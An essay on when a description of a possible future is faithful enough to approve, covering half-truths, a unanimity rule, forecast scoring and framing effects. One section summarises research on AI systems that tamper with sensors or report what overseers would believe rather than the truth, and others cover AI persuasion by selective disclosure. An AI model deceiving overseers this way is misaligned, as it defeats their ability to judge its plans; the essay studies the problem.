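# What makes a description of a possible future faithful enough to base approval on

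## Why approval of a future needs a standard for descriptions

Many decisions amount to approving a future, meaning a possible course of events that would follow from a plan, including its uncertainties. A town votes on a harbour plan, a patient consents to an operation, and in some proposals for keeping artificial intelligence under control, a person reviews the intended results of an AI system's plan and approves or rejects them. These people cannot inspect the future itself, because it has not happened yet and much of it may depend on chance. They inspect a description, meaning any account of the future in words, figures or pictures, usually produced by somebody else.

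The evaluator is the person or group who approves or rejects a possible future based on a description of it. The describer is the person, institution or AI system that writes that description. A future contains far more than any description can hold, so the describer has to choose what to include, in what order and in what words. Checking the description for errors is not enough, because these choices can also affect the verdict. A describer who wants a particular verdict can sometimes get it without writing a false sentence.

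Suppose that an invented coastal town is considering a flood barrier. The barrier would cut the yearly chance of a severe flood from 5% to 1%. It would also remove 200 homes, end 60 fishing jobs and close the harbour to large ships. The planning office could send residents either of two leaflets. The first gives only the benefits:

> The barrier will cut the yearly chance of a severe flood from 5% to 1%.

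The second gives only the costs:

> The barrier will remove 200 homes, end 60 fishing jobs and close the harbour to large ships.

A resident who reads only the first leaflet will probably approve of the barrier. The same resident, with the same values, could well reject it after reading only the second. Each leaflet is a half-truth: everything in it is accurate, but it misleads because of what it leaves out. A reader of the first doesn't learn that anyone would lose a home, and a reader of the second may see no reason to build the barrier.

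### How true statements steer a verdict

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying outright. A planning office is paltering if it sends out the first leaflet hoping that nobody asks about the homes.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, designed for another purpose, in which a persuader can win by disclosing only some of the facts. In one version, a person or program chooses between three policy proposals, each of which affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the chooser doesn't know four of them. In the worked example,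 the chooser initially prefers proposal C, while the persuader wants A. The persuader reveals that A speeds up development, which the chooser likes, and that C reduces safety, so the chooser switches to A. If the persuader also reveals the other two missing facts, that B speeds up development and raises trust, the chooser switches to B.

In the first experiment, the chooser was a program that picked whichever proposal best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. It had no biases and did not react to tone, so persuaders could steer it only by selecting which facts to disclose. It also did not ask what had been left out, as a warier reader might have. When persuaders could see what the chooser knew and valued, OpenAI's model o3 won 65% of its games and humans won 22%. When they had to ask for this information, o3 won 6% and humans won 29%. For o3, at least, steering by selection depended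 heavily on already knowing what the chooser knew and valued. People were easier to move than the program, but not mainly through selection. When human choosers acted on their own values, o3 won 66% of its games, but Moore and colleagues calculate that the same disclosures would have moved the program in only 12%.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the two leaflets. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of only the benefits or only the harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw the benefits summary had attitudes about 0.38 points more positive on a six-point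 scale, and those who saw the harms summary had attitudes about 0.40 points more negative. These shifts are modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation each way, but they happened with the opposing facts on the same page. The experiment is not a clean test of truthful selection, because some of the material was factually wrong and the researchers had to tell participants so afterwards.

Readers may not notice how a description influences them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 278 people on summaries of product reviews, found that participants often underestimated how far the AI summaries had influenced them, so asking evaluators whether they feel manipulated is a weak safeguard. A preference for facts is not much protection, because the facts presented are not always a fair sample and can still persuade. According to earlier research surveyed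 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the factual richness of an AI model's answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or the size of the model. Handing the evaluation to an AI system does not obviously help either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that true fragments, suitably selected and arranged, led twelve of fourteen models to accept unsupported claims more than 65% of the time.

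### The price of a handmade violin

The difficulty arises even for a describer who sincerely wants to learn what a person values, because the question still has to be worded somehow.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people would want), observes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Somebody explaining an idea is not thinking about their taste in music, though they could answer a question about it at once. Armstrong proposes defining a person's preferences by the judgements they would make in response to short hypothetical prompts, such as a question from a friend, an email, or something on a television in the background. Each prompt has to be brief and the first within a short period, such as a week, because otherwise the AI system trying to learn the person's values could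 end up changing them. Nobody could put all these prompts to a person, so the system would have to estimate the responses.

A "one-step" hypothetical is a question about something the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong expects people's answers to contradict each other depending on how and when the question is asked, and more often for unfamiliar questions than for everyday ones. If that is right, it is a problem for approving futures, because a large plan raises mostly unfamiliar questions. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up an answer on the spot, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both.

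The worked example is a person pricing a small violin. If the system asked for the price at many different times and in many different wordings, the answers would vary, with a mean of around 5.5. The person would give different prices in the morning, around midday and in the evening, and a different price again when the question accurately described the violin as handmade. To decide which price is the real one, one could give extra weight to the evening answers, since there are fewer of them, which would raise the average a little. One could also try to settle whether the liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or a passing warm feeling. In practice, the system could ask only once or perhaps twice before the person's attitude to the violin began to shift, and Armstrong treats later answers as tainted. One commenter doubted this, arguing that opinions usually become more valid with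 longer thought.

Both descriptions of the violin are accurate, but only one includes the word "handmade", and that changes how much the person values it. If the asking price falls between the two valuations, the person would buy the violin under one description and refuse it under the other.

### The unanimity rule

Armstrong's wider programme handles contradictions of this kind by weighting the conflicting preferences and adding them up. That is natural when the aim is a single estimate of what someone values. The drawback for approval is that an average depends on how many questions of each kind went into it, as the violin example shows. Someone describing the barrier could raise its average verdict by writing ten cheerful leaflets for every gloomy one.

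A more cautious remedy is to let a future through only if it wins approval however one faithfully describes it. Write F for a future. Some descriptions of F will meet whatever standard of faithfulness is in force. These are its admissible descriptions, and together they make up its framing set, A(F). For each description d, let v(d) be the verdict that the evaluator would give after reading d, either "approve" or "reject". The unanimity rule is then:

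**F passes if and only if v(d) = approve for every d in A(F).**

Ten leaflets praising the plan now count for no more than one, but a single admissible description that leads to a rejection is enough to stop it.

This demand is easily confused with a weaker one, that the verdict should not depend on the description: v(d) = v(d′) for any two descriptions d and d′ in A(F). A future that everybody would reject under every description meets the weaker demand.

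| Verdicts across A(F) | Same verdict under every description? | Result under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| All approve | Yes | F passes |
| All reject | Yes | F fails |
| Some approve, some reject | No | F fails |

The rule must require at least one admissible description, because if A(F) is empty, the condition holds trivially and F passes without anyone having read anything. The verdict v(d) is also hypothetical, since a resident who has read the first leaflet cannot judge the second as if they hadn't. A town could give different leaflets to different random groups of residents, but it would then be assuming that the groups are interchangeable.

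The closest formal precedent comes from welfare economics. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) uses only people's choices to judge what makes them better off, even when those choices are inconsistent. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner would not count as part of the options, such as when the choice is made or how information is presented. Option x beats option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of these conditions. The paper also proves that this is equivalent to treating each condition as a separate self and requiring every self to prefer x, provided that the choices made under any one condition are consistent with each other and every condition can occur with every menu of options. For the barrier, the resident who read about floods and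 the resident who read about lost homes would each have a veto.

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's criterion here, treat building the barrier and leaving things as they are as the two options, and the descriptions as the ancillary conditions. Approval means choosing the barrier. If every description leads to the same choice, their criterion and the unanimity rule select the same option. If the choice depends on the description, their criterion leaves the options unranked, whereas the unanimity rule rejects the barrier, so things stay as they are. That seems sensible if the plan is drastic and hard to reverse. It is less obviously sensible for the town, where leaving things as they are means a 5% chance of a severe flood every year, and nobody has had to describe or approve that future.

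Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a decision were part of the option, no option would ever appear in two decisions, and people's choices would offer no guidance about anything else. This is a problem for the objection that the barrier under two descriptions is two different options, so that no real conflict exists. To tell which features belong to the option, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, but the moment at which the original chooser would have decided does not carry over in the same way. By that test, the loss of 200 homes is part of the future, while the order in which a leaflet mentions it is part of the description.

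### Three conditions on a faithful description

Whether a future is approved depends on which descriptions A(F) contains. If any text could enter it, an opponent could block the barrier by writing that it will collapse in the first storm. If it held only the leaflet that the planning office prefers, unanimity would be a formality. The strictness of the standard therefore affects which futures are approved, including, at worst, futures that a planner has designed to pass inspection. Bernheim and Rangel face the same question when they allow an analyst to discard some choices as poor guides to welfare, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. They want the analyst to state the grounds openly and, where possible, base them on objective criteria.

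The grounds for judging a description fall under three headings: accuracy, completeness and balance. A description is accurate if what it states about the future, including the probabilities, is correct. It is complete if it includes every material fact, meaning every fact important enough to the verdict that a faithful description must include it. It is balanced if it gives the facts for and against the future the prominence they deserve, as judged by a stated measure.

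Both of the town's leaflets are accurate but incomplete. A third leaflet could give all the figures but put the fall in flood risk in the headline and the 200 homes in a footnote on the back. It would meet the first two conditions but, by most measures, fail the third.

Accountants already use a similar scheme. ACT Wiki's *Faithful representation* summarises the framework behind International Financial Reporting Standards, under which a faithful representation is, as far as possible, complete, neutral and free from error. These qualities correspond fairly closely to completeness, balance and accuracy. The framework's chapter on the subject, *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, published by the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB), defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions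 of a report's main users. "Obscuring" would cover the footnote. The chapter sets no uniform numerical threshold for materiality because materiality depends on the organisation.

Other fields have worked on parts of this problem for their own purposes. Philosophers have asked what a person would want if fully informed. Psychologists have measured which rewordings change people's choices, most famously by describing a programme in terms of either the lives it would save or the deaths it would allow. Economists have modelled what a self-interested seller will reveal, and courts and regulators have had to decide when a prospectus or a consent form misleads. Nobody has combined this work into a settled theory, and it is unclear how well any of it applies to descriptions of a large and uncertain future. The AASB chapter acknowledges that applying its standards to forward-looking information may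 involve different considerations. An auditor can check a stock figure by counting what is in the warehouse, but a resident has no comparable way to check the 1% figure. Even a severe flood in the barrier's first year would not show that it was wrong.

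## When a statement about the future is accurate

Although residents cannot look up the true chance of a flood, an engineer acting for them can check most of what the 1% figure is based on. Part of the basis is present facts, such as how high past storms raised the water and how tall the barrier would be. Another part is a causal model of how wind, tide and gates combine to put water in the streets. The rest is assumptions that neither the facts nor the model settle, such as that the sea will rise by no more than 30 centimetres and that somebody will keep maintaining the gates. Mistakes in any of the three parts can be found years before a storm.

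The first leaflet's single sentence also contains two forecasts. Each is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the town takes a particular course:

**P(severe flood in a year, if the town builds the barrier) = 1%**

**P(severe flood in a year, if it does not) = 5%**

The planners cannot get these figures from records alone. Records could easily show that towns with barriers flood more often than towns without them, because towns that flood a lot are the ones that build barriers. The planners couldn't use that comparison to predict what a barrier would do here.

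Probabilities must also be consistent with one another. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that people who know different things may properly give the same event different probabilities, so no single value is correct for everybody. They add that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how probabilities relate. Readers can still use those constraints to find errors with a calculator. For example, if a severe flood has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. A planning office that printed 5% a year on one page and 15% a decade on the next would have made a mistake.

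### Calibration and the Brier score

Once the outcomes of many forecasts are known, there are good ways to judge the forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

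Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chance of a flood next year in each of ten towns. Two of the towns then flood, both of them low-lying.

| Forecaster | Four low-lying towns (two flood) | Six other towns (none flood) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| B | 50% each | 0% each | 0.10 |

Both are perfectly calibrated on this small sample. B scores better because B could tell which towns were at risk, which calibration alone does not measure.

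The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is p and announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on this property to compare AI systems on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where every question resolves to yes or no on a known date, regardless of any judge's opinion.

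Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast about the flood barrier cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. It can be given a Brier score, but one score is very weak evidence of how good the forecast was. After one year without a severe flood, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001, one who said 5% scores 0.0025, and one who said 0% has a perfect score. Additional years add evidence slowly. Ten flood-free years are only about 1.5 times as likely if the true yearly chance is 1% as they are if it is 5%. It would take about 73 flood-free years in a row for the record to be twenty times as likely under 1% as under 5%, and most of the residents who approved the barrier would have died by then.

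A forecaster's record on other questions is some evidence that a new forecast is accurate, if the new question resembles the old ones. Accurate forecasts of storms a month ahead are decent evidence that the forecaster can predict storms a year ahead, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what the coast will be like in 2150.

Forecasts can be scored against other forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market that does this for questions that can never be settled. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets encourage honest reporting only if the participants share a common prior, meaning that they held the same beliefs before each received their own information. That condition rarely holds among people arguing about a flood barrier.

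### Futures that nobody carries out

If a plan is rejected, waiting won't show whether the forecast about it was accurate. If the town turns down the barrier, there will be no outcome to compare with the forecast of life with the barrier. The same problem arises in futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by prediction market. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that a market on the effects of a policy shuts down if the policy loses, because the event it was about can no longer occur.

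The missing outcomes also distort the forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, observe that when only the forecast for the chosen action can earn a score, some actions become more valuable to the expert than others. Suppose the town will build the barrier only if it cuts the yearly chance of a flood by at least ten percentage points, and pays an expert more for a lower Brier score. An honest expert reports 5% without the barrier and 1% with it. The town doesn't build, and the expert's expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the expert instead reports 20% without the barrier, the town builds it and can never check that forecast. Only the 1% forecast is scored, and the expected score improves to 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The expert has no stake in the barrier itself, but gains from exaggerating because floods are easier to predict once it is built.

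A known remedy is to decide partly at random. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a result by Chen and others that honesty becomes the best policy again if the decision maker gives every option some chance of selection and scales up the score of unlikely options to match. If the town left a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what it preferred, it would multiply the expert's score by 100 whenever it did the opposite. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must then sometimes carry out an option that is forecast to be worse, and that the less often it does so, the more erratic the payments and the larger the worst-case losses. A town would probably not agree to demolish 200 homes at random to keep its forecasters honest.

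Researchers have proposed gentler arrangements. *Proxy Forecasting* replaces the missing outcome with a stand-in that does not depend on the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who would otherwise skew their forecasts to suit their stake in the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest. In a toy environment, AI models trained this way did not learn to make predictions that influence the outcome, even where the environment rewarded doing so.

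Payment for accuracy can elicit only limited information, though. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* also reports a finding by Oesterheld and Conitzer that when the forecasts drive the decision, a decision maker can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. That is a poor substitute for a description, because a resident wants to hear about homes, jobs and floods separately, and an expected utility combines them, already weighted, into one number.

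Under the unanimity rule, overly pessimistic errors are harder to discover than overly optimistic ones. If a description makes the barrier sound safer than it is, the town builds it and may eventually discover the error. But one rejection is enough to stop the plan, so when a description wrongly predicts that the barrier will fail, no later event exposes the mistake, and any check has to come before the verdict.

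### What accountants mean by "free from error"

Accountants regularly publish estimates of values that nobody can observe, and their rules focus on how a company produced the estimate. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, an estimate of an unobservable price can be a faithful representation even though nobody can determine whether it is accurate. It qualifies if the report clearly calls it an estimate and explains the nature and limits of the process behind it, and if the company chose and applied a suitable process without error. An estimate can be "free from error" in this sense and still prove inexact.

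The AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful sustainability-related financial information*, part of a voluntary Australian standard, applies the same idea to forecasts. Under it, companies should identify forecasts as forecasts, base them on reasonable inputs, and describe their assumptions and methods. Statements of judgement about the future should reflect both the judgement and the information behind it. A forecast can give a range and its probabilities instead of a single figure, since independent observers can verify those too. The IASB's *IFRS Practice Statement 1 Management Commentary* (2025) covers the narrative that accompanies a company's accounts, including discussion of the company's prospects. According to Grant Thornton's *IASB issues revised 'Practice Statement on management commentary'*, that narrative should also be complete, neutral and free from error.

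The planning office could rewrite its claim to meet this standard:

> Our model, fitted to 80 years of tide records, puts the yearly chance of a severe flood at about 1% with the barrier and 5% without it. We assume that the sea rises by no more than 30 centimetres and that the gates close when needed. Other reasonable assumptions give between 0.5% and 3% with the barrier.

This statement is better than the original, whatever the weather turns out to be, because an outside engineer could test every part of it now, much as an accountant does when preparing an assurance report on a forecast.

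The approach works fairly well for the barrier, because engineers have used such models on many coasts and have seen where they go wrong. It works much less well for a plan whose main effects are a century away. The accounting test requires an "appropriate" process, and people establish that a process is appropriate largely by using it, comparing its forecasts with outcomes and correcting it. No method of forecasting a town's economy in 2150 has been tested and corrected in this way. Two careful teams could choose different models, apply them without error, label everything properly and arrive at 1% and 15%. Both statements would pass the test, and under the unanimity rule the more pessimistic one could then determine the decision.

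Under the IFRS Foundation's framework, a company facing very high uncertainty may give the uncertain estimate with an explanation, or substitute a slightly less relevant figure that it can estimate with less uncertainty. The framework also says that in limited circumstances no estimate is useful. For the distant future, that could mean describing the present facts, the mechanism and the main unknowns without giving a percentage. Some evaluators would find this frustrating, but a precise figure from an untested method would give them false confidence.

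### Detailed stories

Forecasts often reach people as stories. The planning office might describe a winter night in which a storm arrives at three in the morning, the gates close within twenty minutes and the bakery opens as usual. Every step is possible, but the detail can make the whole sequence seem more likely than it is.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. One group judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of the earthquake and flood is also a case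 of the flood. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A).

Experts also showed the effect. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who judged the suspension alone put it at 0.14%, while those who judged it together with a Russian invasion of Poland put the probability of both at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

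These two experiments compared different groups. People who read the shorter version may not have thought of the invasion, so the longer version may have given its readers a real reason to raise their estimates. That may well explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain the best-known case, in which the same people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned about discrimination at university, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer. Later studies have reproduced the result for Linda, though not for every character sketch that researchers have tried. Whatever the explanation, someone describing a possible future can make an outcome seem more likely by adding a plausible cause.

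Stories make plans, in particular, seem more likely to succeed than they are. A plan succeeds through a chain of steps that each look likely, and it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely, so success is easier to narrate. Yet seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of going right will all go right only 48% of the time.

A detailed story chosen to represent a range of outcomes can seem typical and still be rare. Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of one group of Stanford students thought a weight between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of female students there than a weight over 135 pounds. But 78% of other students correctly chose the women over 135 pounds when asked which group was larger. A story about the barrier's most typical winter has the same problem, because hardly any actual winter would match it.

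Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help to set bounds on a probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to judge how likely something is. A reasonable rule would allow an accurate description to include a story as an illustration, provided that the describer gives the probability of the whole class of outcomes it illustrates and explains how they chose the story. Random choice would be fairest, because few planning offices would pick a story with a severe flood by hand. If the planners simulated many fifty-year histories of the town with the barrier, with a constant 1% chance of a severe flood each year, and printed five at random, about two of the five would include a severe flood.

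### True in whose words

A sentence can pass all these checks and still mislead if the describer and the evaluator use its words differently. The engineers might use "severe flood" to mean water more than 3.2 metres above the harbour mark, while a resident probably takes it to mean water in people's kitchens. If the lowest streets flood at 2.8 metres, the 1% figure could be right in the engineers' sense and badly wrong in the resident's. In this case, the resident can easily clear up the difference by asking the engineers what they mean.

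An accurate but misleading description may be hard to fix if it comes from an AI system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what a camera would show after each. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they would like. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video is then accurate, because the camera will show a diamond, but the people approve a future in which the diamond is gone.

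Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious training data are cases in which people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on them. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, which is when the answer matters most. An evaluator's satisfaction with a description is therefore not evidence that the description is accurate.

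Christiano and colleagues try several remedies and find a possible failure in each. One is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a whole human mind. But translation becomes the more complicated task if the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough. The predictor might track the positions of atoms, or use patterns people have no words for, and contain nothing that neatly corresponds to "diamond". They call this a mismatch of ontologies, meaning the basic concepts a model uses to represent the world. They discard a remedy as soon as they find one plausible case that defeats it, so their counterexamples do not show that it would fail on most real systems. But they also consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers. A description of a large plan uses words like "community" and "livelihood", and even a perfect translator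 would have to choose among their meanings.

ARC later studied whether one could avoid translating every concept and instead detect when a good-looking prediction arises by an unusual route. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an analogy with prime numbers to explain why even this might fail. To test whether n is prime, the Fermat test picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561, for every choice of a. Someone with only this test could not tell those numbers from primes. A predictor might likewise be unable to distinguish real diamonds from faked ones, in which case there would be no honest answer to extract from it.

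Mathematicians eventually found better tests for primes, and ARC had no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, the post's author put only about a 20% chance on a general guarantee that would be both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. One fallback is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier than fooling them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's page for a later project on the problem, also starts from the difficulty that researchers have no surefire way to recover what a model knows and they don't.

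### Why both leaflets survive

A description still has to be accurate. Otherwise the evaluator would be judging some other future, and anyone could veto the barrier by inventing a disaster. But the checks apply only to the statements a description contains. Once the planners have labelled their flood figures as estimates, listed the assumptions and explained what they count as a severe flood, the first leaflet passes even though it doesn't mention the homes. The second leaflet also passes if its figures are right.

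An accurate description stays accurate when a whole statement is removed from it. The town has four facts to report: the flood risk, the homes, the jobs and the harbour. There are fifteen ways to choose one or more of them, and all fifteen give an accurate description. If accuracy were the only condition, the framing set would always include a leaflet listing only the plan's drawbacks, and the unanimity rule would block almost any plan with a serious one.

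## When two true wordings say the same thing

The fifteen accurate leaflets about the barrier contain different facts. If a resident approves after reading about floods and objects after reading about homes, the different facts alone may explain the change. Wording is clearly responsible only when two descriptions carry the same information and still lead to different verdicts, and it is hard to say when two descriptions carry the same information.

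The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen provides a useful way to put the question. Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of his Dewey Lectures, analyses moral principles by the kinds of information they allow a judgement to use. A limit of this kind is also an invariance requirement: the judgement must treat cases alike if they are alike in all the permitted information. For example, if a health official may consider only the number of deaths, two policies with equal deaths must rank equally, whoever dies and however much the policies cost. Applied to descriptions, with I(d) for the information in d that a verdict may use, the requirement is:

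**If I(d) = I(d′), then v(d) = v(d′).**

Anyone who defends different verdicts on the two wordings must therefore point to some permitted information that differs between them. Much of the dispute about framing is over what belongs in I, the set of permitted information.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

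| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treat the two versions as the same problem. In their explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the certain option. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which favours the gamble.

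If the two groups were interchangeable, at least half of these people would have changed their choice with the wording, and at most 22% would have chosen the certain programme under both. A town that decided by majority and printed only the "saved" version would adopt the certain programme, but the programme would fail under the unanimity rule with both versions admissible.

Later studies have confirmed the effect, though usually with a smaller gap. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the certain option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss. The review also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found the effect. *Online panels in social science research* reports that the share choosing the certain programme fell from 73.7% with the gain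 wording to 41.0% with the loss wording in one online sample, and from 63.7% to 37.1% in another.

### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that researchers had been wrong to use logical equivalence as the test of whether two statements say the same thing. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Since speakers usually have reasons for their wording, logically equivalent statements can fail to be information-equivalent.

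Suppose that a hospital's treatments are equally likely to be better or worse than average. Doctors quote a survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and otherwise quote a mortality rate. A patient who hears "80% survive" should then put the chance that the treatment is better than average at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two in three. A patient who hears "20% die" should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or one in four. In general, where C is some background condition and "A" and "B" are the two wordings:

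**If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").**

People do seem to choose words this way. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% reported the number of black results if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. Participants tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team, with identical success rates. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to describe their team by its success rate.

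Listeners respond to the pattern too. Participants with one full glass and one empty glass were asked to pour water from one into the other, then set out "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questionnaires suggested that they didn't know what the experiment was testing.

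A patient who prefers a treatment with an "80% survival rate" to one with a "20% mortality rate" may be responding sensibly to a hint in the wording. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this account with the traditional one, in which people rate "75% lean" beef above "25% fat" beef because "lean" has more pleasant associations. The experiments support the direction of the shift in preference but don't establish that people shift by the right amount.

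The evidence on the disease problem is thinner, as Sher and McKenzie acknowledge. In an unpublished experiment, they told people how many would be saved and how many would die in each outcome, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This suggests "200 people will be saved" works partly as a recommendation. But most participants described the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", which the original problem doesn't use. Inference from a speaker's words also can't explain every effect of reference points. Kühberger describes an experiment with starlings that had learned to expect either one pellet of food or seven. Their choices between a steady four pellets and an even chance of two or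 six showed an effect comparable to the human one.

The hint in a wording is useful to someone approving a plan only if the describer is candid. A planning office that wants its barrier will pick the favourable wording whatever the facts, and residents who take that wording as evidence about the barrier will be misled. The town could prevent this by choosing the wording with a coin toss and telling everybody so. Kühberger notes, following Sher and McKenzie, that two wordings would be fully equivalent only if the choice between them were random. The announcement may not work completely, though, because people may still read a hint into the wording out of habit, given how readily they responded to "half-empty" without noticing.

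Fisher, in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether information about the reference point belongs to a sentence's meaning or only to its use. If it belongs to the meaning, quoting a "mortality rate" for an unusually safe treatment would be close to false; otherwise, the statement is true but misleading.

### "At least 200"

A different challenge is that many people may not read the two versions of the disease problem as equivalent. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, notes that a bare number often means "at least" that number. A programme that saves at least 200 people could save more, and one in which at least 400 die could save fewer. Someone who reads the numbers this way can choose the certain programme in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version without inconsistency.

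In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood "200" or "400". Of the participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel completed the certain option so that it mentioned both the 200 and the 400, only 24% chose "at least" and 59% chose "exactly". With both options complete, the wording had no detectable effect on choices.

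Context also changes how people interpret the numbers. When Mandel told participants that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71% of those who read the "saved" version took 200 to be a maximum.

Attempts to repeat the main result have given this explanation less support. In another of Mandel's experiments, 58% chose the certain programme in the usual "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. Adding "exactly" changed these figures to 59% and 43%, but with about 38 people in each group, the narrowing could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong difference between the two versions when "exactly" was added. They also report results from a yearly class exercise in which a colleague, Uri Simonsohn, uses "exactly". Across two years and 250 students, 63% chose the certain programme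 when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

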